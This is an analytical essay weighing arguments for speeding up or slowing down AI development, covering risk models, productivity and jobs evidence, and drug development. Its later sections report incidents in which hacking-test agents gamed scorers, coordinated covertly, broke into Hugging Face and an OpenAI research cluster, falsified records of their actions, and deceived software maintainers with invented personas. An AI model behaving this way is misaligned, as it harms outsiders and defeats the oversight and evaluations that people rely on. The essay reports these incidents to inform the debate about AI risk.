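It also leaves out everyone not yet born, and including them changes the answer. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is about what humanity loses by developing technology late. As Bostrom now summarizes it, if future generations count, even very long delays can in theory be best when they lower the risk of extinction. For example, if humanity could otherwise flourish for a billion years, a year's delay loses about a billionth of that future, while extinction loses all of it. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk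 of extinction by more than one in a billion. This holds only if the delay ends, because a permanent pause could also lose most of that future.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

Bostrom reaches a much less patient conclusion in 2026 because he counts only people who are already alive. He leaves future generations for later work, so he hasn't necessarily changed his mind. He compares AI development to risky surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation. Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette instead.

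His simplest model compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) immediately with never building it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With a chance *x* that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

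which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. The startling number comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same reasoning would give a threshold of about 33 percent. Few people on either side want to choose between now and never in any case. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, seem to Bostrom to favor building superintelligence after a very long delay.

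He therefore turns to timing. Let *p*₀ be the risk of catastrophe if developers launched today, and suppose that safety work shrinks the risk at a continuous rate *r*. People die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. The delay that gives living people the most expected years of life is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Waiting has a benefit, which is the risk that safety work removes, and a cost, which is the number of people who die in the meantime. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a delay of a little over nine years for an initial risk of 50 percent, about eight months for 20 percent and none at all for 5 percent. Very fast and very slow safety progress both favor an early launch. With fast progress the risk soon falls far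 enough, and with slow progress waiting achieves too little.

These delays are probably too short, because the model has too many people dying in the early years. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, so that people live another 40 years on average. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year of waiting, more than three times the number implied by his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Real death rates are low for most people now and rise as they age. With the actual rate of 0.75 percent, his formula gives a best delay of about eleven years for a 20 percent risk, instead of eight months. Allowing for an aging population reduces that to roughly a decade. For a 5 percent risk, the best delay is still zero. The correction doesn't refute his approach, but it removes much of the support for hurrying at the levels of risk that worry safety-focused people.

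Other changes to the model can lengthen or shorten the best delay. It is usually longer if people are averse to gambling with their lives, or if they care less about the distant future, because centuries of extra life then count for less. It is shorter if life after the launch is better, or if the model gives priority to the worst off, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. A young and comfortable person has good reason to want a later launch than a dying person does. The comparison with surgery fails here, because a patient accepts the risk only for herself, while a developer who launches superintelligence accepts it for everyone, including people who would have refused.

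Bostrom also thinks the best time to pause is late in development. Once a sufficiently capable system exists, researchers can study it directly, and he expects safety to improve quickly for some months. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that stage fast and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" and says it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The plan conflicts with the view of Andreessen, who objects to any deceleration. It is closer to the view of Amodei, who also thinks safety research needs capable models to study but wants to slow down earlier. Bostrom's plan also requires that someone be able to stop at the right moment, and he puts the leading developer's advantage at only a few months.

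### Jones and the value of extra income

In Bostrom's models, the benefit of AI comes mostly from longer lives, but many accelerationists talk more about growth. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much extinction risk would be worth taking for growth alone. He told SIEPR, the Stanford economic policy institute where he is a senior fellow, that AI could matter more than electricity or the internet and be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

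In his first model, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that a society uses AI for *T* years. Consumption per person grows at rate *g*, and each year carries a probability δ of ending the world. Writing *u*(*c*) for the value of a year lived at consumption *c*, and leaving out constants that don't affect the choice, society picks *T* to maximize

e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀e^(*gT*)).

The first term is the chance of surviving and the second is how good life is for the survivors. The best stopping point is where

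*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ.

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. As people get richer, *v* rises, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should keep using AI until a year of life is too valuable to risk for further growth.

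Jones takes *g* as 10 percent, about five times America's historical growth rate, and δ as 1 percent. The ratio is 10, so AI should run until *v* climbs from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and the best plan is to run AI for 40 years. People end up 55 times richer if they survive, but the chance of extinction along the way is one in three. If γ is 2, extra consumption loses its value much faster, and the best plan lasts only four and a half years, with a 57 percent gain in consumption and a 4 percent risk of extinction. If δ is 2 percent, the ratio falls to 5, below the starting *v* of 6, and society should not use AI at all in any of these cases. Jones says that both values of δ are "completely made up", so the results show how sensitive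 the answer is to the assumptions and are not recommendations.

His second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. AI kills everyone immediately with some probability, and otherwise growth is faster forever. Using AI is worthwhile if the risk is below

δ\* = 1 − *U*(without AI) / *U*(with AI),

where *U* is the total value of present and future lives, with later years counting for less. Jones works out this threshold for 10 percent growth and for a "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite at once. He then repeats both calculations on the assumption that AI halves the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, and so doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

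| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7 percent, because when γ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good consumption can make life. If γ is 2 and consumption, *c*, is measured so that the American level today is 1, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Infinite wealth therefore makes a year only a sixth better. That would justify a risk of one in seven if consumption would otherwise stay where it is. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would deliver part of the improvement anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7 percent.

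On Jones's more cautious assumptions, with γ at 2 or 3, abundance alone justifies very little risk of extinction, however great it is, because its benefit is capped. The benefit of longer lives is not capped in this way, and it can be weighed directly against extinction because both are counted in years of life. Including it raises the highest acceptable risk of extinction to between 26 and 31 percent, so nearly all the case for taking a large risk has to come from medicine. This is a problem for Andreessen's manifesto, which treats growth and saved lives as parts of one case.

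Jones also finds that including future people doesn't always favor caution. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't extend lives, giving more weight to the future cuts the threshold from 7.1 to 3.1 percent (with γ at 2), because there is more to lose. If AI also extends lives, the threshold rises from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. Jones and Bostrom (2003) appear to disagree because they address different questions. Jones compares using AI with never using it, so rejecting AI denies longer lives to every future generation. If society can wait and use AI later, those generations still get longer lives and lose nothing from the delay.

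Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tom Houlden extended the model to include pauses, but a coding error made his program return suboptimal solutions. In August 2025 he announced that, with the code corrected, some pause is optimal in certain cases.

These economists' and philosophers' models treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones acknowledges this as a weakness. Many people think extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to recover, and they would set the thresholds for acceptable risk lower.

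In Jones's model, poor people have the most reason to gamble on growth, because extra income would transform their lives, and rich people have the least. Wealthy investors should therefore be among the most cautious people in the debate. Some of them aren't, which suggests that they think the risk is tiny, expect AI to bring them more than income, or aren't reasoning this way.

### The comparison with slow drug approval

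Accelerationists often compare slow AI deployment with slow drug approval. When a regulator approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and their families may sue, but when it takes too long to approve a good one, no one records the people who die waiting as victims of the delay. Officials therefore have more to fear from approving a drug too early, and they may be more cautious than patients would want. An AI regulator would face the same pressure, which is a good argument for setting it deadlines and making it publish the likely harm from its delays.

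Caution also saves lives. Around 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, withheld approval from thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. The comparison with drug regulation doesn't by itself show whether too much caution or too much haste is more common with AI.

The comparison with drug approval also has limits. By the time a company seeks approval for a drug, it has trial results, so economists can estimate how many people a year's delay kills. Nobody has comparable results for cures that a future model might discover. A drug trial exposes a few hundred or a few thousand volunteers, whereas a dangerous AI system can harm people who never used it. Regulators can usually withdraw a bad drug, but not every mistake with AI can be reversed.

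Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because many new treatments must first pass long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. If trials are holding medicine back, running them faster would save lives without any change in frontier AI development. An accelerationist who cares mainly about deaths has reason to push for faster trials first, since they don't add to the risk of losing control of AI.

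### How much risk a year removes

None of these calculations can show how much safer a year of delay would make AI. Bostrom assumes a rate of safety progress, and Jones leaves it out. Yet whether delay is worthwhile often depends on that rate, and the more deaths AI is expected to prevent, the higher the rate must be. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 percent and a year of safety work lowers it by a twentieth, to 9.5 percent. By the earlier arithmetic, which counts only people now alive, a year's delay is expected to save more lives than it loses if AI would prevent a tenth or even half of deaths, but not if AI would prevent them all.

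Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could make matters worse. Work might move to less careful developers or into secret military programs. Computer hardware might keep improving, so that AI would advance in a sudden and more dangerous leap when the pause ended. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to accept another when they needed it. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are. The risks are greater for a government ban than for a single company giving up part of its lead, because the company's pause would end when a competitor caught up.

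Developers who don't know the size of the risk can base their launch date on test results. In a further model, Bostrom supposes that developers start out unsure how dangerous their system is and test it repeatedly as they make it safer. Their best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Altman and Brockman's proposed thresholds have a similar logic. How much either approach helps depends on the tests. Those in Bostrom's model can identify a clearly terrible system, but they usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk of catastrophe from a 20 percent risk.

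## Do the benefits depend on moving the frontier quickly?

Delaying frontier models by a year delays AI's benefits by a year only if existing models can't provide them. A company that hasn't yet put last year's model to use loses little if next year's model comes late. The accelerationist's second premise, that the benefits depend on speed at the frontier, therefore holds only to the extent that the remaining gains require more capable models rather than wider use of existing ones.

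### How much of today's AI companies use

At Dreamforce, Amodei estimated that businesses have realized only 5 to 10 percent of the value of current models. This is the best-known argument that they would lose little if the frontier moved more slowly. His example, reported by Huxiu, was Anthropic's chief commercial officer, who still tracks sales in Salesforce's software but no longer reads through its dashboards. Instead, he asks Claude for the week's ten largest deals, the ten the company is most likely to lose, what the stalled ones have in common and how to win them back. Many other companies could do the same, but Amodei thinks very few have worked out how.

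If he is right, even companies that doubled the value they got from AI every year would need three to four years to get the full value from today's models. But he gave no method for the estimate, and nobody can measure the full value of a technology while people are still finding uses for it. The estimate also helps his company, which sells existing models and wants customers and investors to stay calm about slower progress. His co-founder Jack Clark expects models to keep improving very fast but to spread through the economy more slowly than most people assume, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026).

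Surveys of businesses partly support Amodei. *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) for the consulting firm McKinsey, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent were scaling up AI agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share among smaller companies stayed at 22 percent. Only 37 percent of respondents said AI had added anything to their company's profit before interest and taxes, about the same as in 2025, although 80 percent said it made them personally more productive.

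Profits from AI may have grown even though the 37 percent figure stayed flat, because a company that gained a little last year and a lot this year counts once each time. Respondents also gave opinions rather than audited figures. But about 6 percent credited AI with at least 5 percent of profit and called its effect significant, and this share hasn't grown either. These companies stand out because they redesigned their work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines. They may be well-run companies that would succeed with any new tool. Even so, they had access to the same models as everyone else, so better models can't explain why they did better.

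An older survey supports the same conclusion. École Normale Supérieure (2026) describes a study of about 6,000 executives in four countries, more than 80 percent of whom reported no change in sales per employee over three years. Capable agents did not exist for much of that period, so the survey is a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

### Where the gains stop in software

Programmers took up AI early and have used several generations of it, so software is the best place to see what a stronger model adds. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier and compared what the two did next. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents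 that work unattended, made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes to the code) and worked on 50 percent more projects, but published only 30 percent more releases. Four large app marketplaces gained new apps, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another, at 0.25. That is very low. A simplified version of their model for one stage is

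*Y* = [½*X*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3)]^(−1/3),

where *X* is the work arriving from the stage before, *H* is the human effort available to deal with it and *Y* is what comes out. The exponent follows from their estimate, but the equal weights are only an illustration. If *X* and *H* both start at 1, doubling *X* raises output by 21 percent. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 percent, because people can't review and release it any faster.

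This result supports both sides. A new model that only writes code faster would add almost nothing, but one that took over the reviewing could remove the bottleneck. Evidence suggests that stronger tools have helped in this way. Autocomplete, the earliest tool, raised releases by 10 percent, a third of the combined effect of all three generations. Demirer and colleagues also find signs that the newer agents contribute at later stages.

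One company has already handed much of its code review to AI. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output of pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for review) within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. After ten months, output per active developer was 2.09 times its earlier level, although the paper's preferred estimate of the effect of AI alone is 1.46 times. The load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is reassuring, but that measure misses faults nobody has noticed yet.

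Nobody can tell how much of the company's gain came from practice and how much from better models. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more, which suggests that practice matters. But three new Claude models came out during the study. The researchers looked for a jump in output after each release, but they found an equally large jump in a month with no release, so their method couldn't separate the two causes.

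The results for old software are more encouraging for accelerationists. AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories begun since 2022 but by 12 percent in older ones, and the 12 percent gain could be due to chance. Many businesses run on old software, so they may need better models before they see much benefit. The company studied also gave its engineers unlimited access to AI tools, so most employers would probably gain less.

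### What the growth forecasts missed

In 2024, forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth ranged from negligible to transformative. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, predicted that total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labor and capital used to produce it, would rise by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Walsh, in *A new look at the economics of AI*, reports that Goldman Sachs expected AI to add 7 percent to global GDP over ten years and that McKinsey put the gain at $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year. These figures measure different things, but they also reflect very different expectations.

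Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of tasks it would affect by the average saving on each. In Fortune (2024), he put these at 4.6 percent and about 14 percent, which multiply to roughly 0.64 percent. He took the savings from early trials of generative AI. *AI Economics* (2026), a personal blog, compares his inputs with those behind an estimate Anthropic made in January 2026. Both start from tasks that account for just under a fifth of wages, but Acemoglu assumes that only about a quarter of that work will be worth giving to AI. A one-hour task took about 45 minutes with AI in the trials he used, and about six minutes in the Claude conversations Anthropic studied. Anthropic's method gives 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after adjustments, compared with Acemoglu's 0.06.

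Anthropic's figure probably overstates the gains from AI, since people tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well. If it is roughly right, it supports wider use of AI more than faster development. Cutting an hour-long task to six minutes saves 90 percent of the time, so even a perfect model could save only the remaining 10 percent. Further gains would have to come from tasks that AI can't yet do, or from discoveries and products that an estimate based on existing tasks leaves out. Acemoglu's estimate has barely changed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, gives it as roughly 0.55 percent over the next decade, as of June 2026.

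American productivity figures don't yet show who is right. Output per hour grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, according to a paper by the economist Chad Syverson for the Economic Innovation Group (2026). He doubts that AI alone started the acceleration, because investment in AI was still small when it began. Productivity has grown somewhat more in industries that use more AI, but the pattern could be chance. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder, which rose by just 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, aleximas interprets revised figures from March as the first signs of an effect from AI.

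Syverson also explains why weak figures don't prove that AI has failed. When a company pays staff to reorganize its work around a new technology, its accounts record the cost but not the lasting value of the new organization. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, which economists call the productivity J-curve. With earlier technologies, the low phase could last more than ten years. This is also a reason to doubt that releasing models faster would bring the benefits much sooner. A new model every few months doesn't train a company's staff or redesign its procedures, and it may force the company to redo some of that work.

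### Who bears the cost of moving fast

Fast progress could also put some people out of work or keep them from getting a first job. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied payroll records covering millions of American workers and found no general loss of jobs to AI. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10 percent in less exposed ones. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace, mostly because employers hired fewer of them.

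Remote work may explain some of the decline in junior hiring. Many occupations exposed to AI also suit remote work, which makes beginners harder to train and supervise. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work, taken separately, each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the paper analyzed both together, the effect of remote work remained and most of the effect of AI disappeared. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) reports that Joshua Mask, a researcher there, found lower pay for new workers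 in jobs suited to remote work but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap remains after they account for remote work, has kept widening, and is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. They also admit that it shrinks when they account for education and is larger in their data than in national surveys. Remote work could have started the decline and AI could have prolonged it, since Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025. AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap, but none of these researchers can say how large a part.

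The effect on jobs matters more if accelerationists are right about growth. Syverson notes that past technologies added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two, and that the economy adjusted easily. He thinks the 5 to 10 points a year that some of AI's boosters promise might be more than it could absorb. A slower pace would give workers more time to adjust, though it would also delay the higher incomes that could pay for helping them.

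### From a candidate drug to a treated patient

Medicine provides the strongest moral argument for speed, and it also shows most clearly how little of the waiting happens at a computer.

| Step | Where AI has saved time | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a biological target and designing a molecule | Some projects take months instead of years | Confirming that the target matters in the disease |
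| Laboratory and animal tests | Chemists can make and test fewer molecules | Cells and animals respond at their own speed |
| Human trials | Finding suitable patients, handling data | Recruiting volunteers and watching what happens to them |
| Approval | Preparing and checking documents | The regulator's review, usually most of a year in the United States |
| Manufacture and delivery | Planning and quality checks | Building plants, training staff and paying for treatment |

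The drug rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal lung disease, has gone through several of these steps. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. It had a candidate by early 2021, and says getting there took about 18 months. More than four years later, in June 2025, *Nature Medicine* published the results of a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The results were promising, but a trial that small can't establish that a drug is safe and effective enough for general use.

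Even if AI could design a medicine instantly, patients would still wait a long time for it. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorized it that December. Nearly all of those eleven months went to testing, manufacture and review. Money and organization shortened these steps by years without a more capable AI model. Governments paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and the epidemic also quickly produced enough infections to show that it did.

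The accelerationist's best reply is that AI can also improve the drugs that enter trials. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so a model that raised the success rate from 10 to 20 percent would double the number of new medicines from the same number of trials. More effective drugs also need smaller trials, because researchers need only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. They would still need many patients to find rare harms. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a side effect that affects one person in 1,000, they must treat about 3,000 people.

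By the end of 2023, AI had not clearly raised the overall success rate of drugs in clinical trials. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety. Of these, 21 succeeded, which is better than usual. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the normal rate. These samples are small, and the AI was old by today's standards. Stronger models may choose drug targets better, but confirming that will still require clinical trials.

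### What only stronger models can do

Wider use of old models can't provide every benefit of new ones. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, using a model it had not released. Training people to use a 2024 chatbot better would not have produced that result. In a November guide to the year's main AI debates, the journalist Derek Thompson and a co-author observed that the best models are now used only inside the companies that build them.

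This supports faster development more than faster release, since a company can publish a proof or test a molecule without giving the public the model behind it. Keeping such a model inside the company also again raises Amodei's worry about recursive self-improvement. And not every new model removes the old limits on research. Thompson and his co-author describe an international team that found in July that AI agents couldn't judge when they had adequately solved a scientific problem. The team repeated the work in September with newer models and got similar results.

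Accelerationists also argue that customers pay most for the strongest models, and that this revenue helps build the data centers that run cheaper models for everyone else. About 20 percent of McKinsey's respondents said that costs had limited their use of AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per programmer in nine months. If slower progress frightened investors, companies might build less capacity and prices might stay high. But customers would not leave for a faster rival if a limit applied to every AI developer, and those developers could use computing power they didn't need for training to serve customers.

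Some accelerationist arguments weaken the case for hurrying the next model. Thompson and his co-author describe one used by supporters of selling chips to China, which is that if AI is a normal technology like electricity, the race is about infrastructure and adoption, not who has the best model. Someone who believes this has good reason to want existing models in every office and hospital, but much less reason to fear a year's delay at the frontier.

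### Speeding up defense first

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the debate about speed leaves out the choice of which technologies to develop. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means developing protective technologies faster than those that make attack easier. His examples include air filters, early detection of epidemics, software that can be mathematically proven free of certain faults, and tools that help people judge disputed claims. He shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology and wariness of concentrated power but, unlike the founders of e/acc, doesn't think growth alone will produce the right technologies. The "d" also stands for decentralization and democracy, because he wants protection that doesn't require people to trust a single company or government.

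The main objection is that nobody can sort general-purpose models into defensive and offensive ones, so a developer who makes a model much better at biology or programming in general can't expect only the protective uses to improve. A model that finds a flaw in a program helps both the engineer who wants to repair it and the criminal who wants to exploit it. Knowing how a virus enters a cell is useful for designing a vaccine and perhaps for designing a worse virus.

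Buterin's idea works better for decisions about money and access. Governments can pay for air filters and vaccine factories without training any model, and a developer can let the maintainers of important software use a new model before the public does. The cyberattacks of October 2026 made this head start more urgent. The head start may not last long, though, because people adopt AI for defense as slowly as for every other use. After a model finds a flaw, someone must write a fix and everyone who runs the software must install it. An attacker can still succeed if even one user hasn't installed it.

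In addition to defense, Buterin, the founder of d/acc, is willing to consider a far harsher restriction on AI than anything Amodei has asked Congress to enact. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested that if liability rules proved too weak, governments could require controls in AI chips that would make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Most of that time would be spent preparing defenses.

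## Are the risks overstated?

Jensen Huang, Marc Andreessen, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and many computer security specialists all think that people exaggerate the dangers of AI, but they mean different things by this. They may mean that AI systems are less capable than people fear, that the systems have no tendency to act against instructions, that defenses will contain whatever harm they do, or that making them safe is ordinary engineering. Each claim needs its own evidence, and some are hard to reconcile. For example, an engineer who tries to stop a system from breaking its rules accepts that it might break them, which is at odds with the claim that systems have no tendency to act against instructions.

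| Claim | Who makes it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems are less capable than people fear | LeCun | Systems that complete long and difficult attacks |
| They have no tendency to act against instructions | Andreessen | Systems that do harm nobody asked for |
| Defenses will contain the harm | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor; several security specialists | Attacks that spread faster than people can repair the weaknesses |
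| The problem is ordinary engineering | Huang | Faults that defeat the tests engineers rely on |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the July 2026 attack, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models, though an unreleased research model did most of what followed. The company meant each agent to work alone, without internet access.

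Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from this group. Agents given these tasks rarely gave up. They looked for ways to cheat and found an opening in an internal service that supplied them with software. They wrote messages into it that other agents could read, and they also got it to connect to the internet for them.

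Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

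Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents developed a way to cheat in less than four hours, a method that produced the flag for any task. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others ran experiments that helped the group but were likely to make them fail their own tasks.

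On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon agents were running commands on the company's servers. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Over the following week, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters before its security monitoring raised an alert. None of this helped them, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were trying to beat.

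The investigators disagree somewhat about the agents' motive. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted company employee Adrien Carreira as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, OpenAI still called the search for solutions online "a primary driver". METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had no reason to expect a solution they could steal. OpenAI's report partly supports this view, since it describes agents that already had the right flag but kept attacking Hugging Face because of a check they imagined.

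Learning to deceive an examiner is more serious than stealing answers because it could spoil many tests instead of one. METR found that at least 20 percent of the agents it studied showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7 percent faked small parts of it. In the cases METR examined, the agents' stated purpose was always to trick the automatic scorer, never people. METR had to leave much of the reading to AI models that it describes as often unreliable, and OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions, which did not include how the behavior arose in training.

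### Do AI systems act against instructions?

Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI has no goals because it isn't alive. He wrote that it is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that it won't come to life any more than a toaster will. He may well be right that AI doesn't want things the way a person does, but the July attack didn't require it to. OpenAI's agents had a task and a trained habit of pursuing a passing score, and that was enough to lead them to break into another company's servers. Andreessen's argument rules out hatred of humanity, which few of the researchers he criticizes predict, but not this kind of behavior.

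The agents' written reasoning also shows that many recognized the limits they were crossing. One noted that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another stopped because nobody had asked it to attack Hugging Face, but resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. Some refused to take part, but METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90 percent quickly joined in.

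In July, Kate Klonick (2026) drew a different lesson from the incident, arguing in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about AI "going rogue" was steering regulators toward the wrong remedies. AI companies do have reasons to make their models sound powerful, but the fuller account OpenAI published a month later was also embarrassing for the company. One of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, and the managers who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know what this meant.

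The British government's AI Security Institute saw similar behavior in its own tests, which makes it harder to blame on one company's mistakes or publicity. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These shares are a poor basis for a general rate, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

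That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, invented several people, and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and deliberately allowed internet access. It had neither told the agents to deceive anyone nor told them not to. In several runs, a badly written prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible to complete legitimately, but in others the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed. AISI can't yet tell to what extent the agent believed the people it was deceiving were real.

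This evidence shows that AI agents sometimes harm outsiders while pursuing a task, without anyone asking them to. OpenAI's agents also broke through technical barriers and overrode objections they had written down themselves. There is much less evidence that these models defy clear, specific orders from the person they are working for, and neither incident involved an agent pursuing a long-term aim of its own. Everything investigators found is consistent with the claim that today's systems have no settled hostility to people, which is weaker than Andreessen's claim.

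### Are the systems less capable than people fear?

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. In 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He thinks language models can't reach human-level intelligence, because they learn from text and have little grasp of the physical world.

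In 2023 LeCun gave a mathematical reason to expect such models to fail at long tasks. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of containing a mistake that ruins the result, then the chance that an answer of *n* pieces is right is

(1 − *e*)^*n*.

If each piece of an answer has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 pieces would be right 37 percent of the time, and one of 500 pieces less than 1 percent. By this reasoning, a hacking campaign that takes days should almost certainly fail.

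The argument is weakest where it assumes that a mistake ruins everything after it, because an agent can run a command, see that it failed and try another. The agents made plenty of mistakes in July. Some crashed their own machines, and others blocked one another's work and ignored requests to stop. But they shared what they learned, so the rest could often avoid repeating one agent's mistake. LeCun could still be right that language models will never match people's general abilities, but the agents didn't need to match them to break into Hugging Face.

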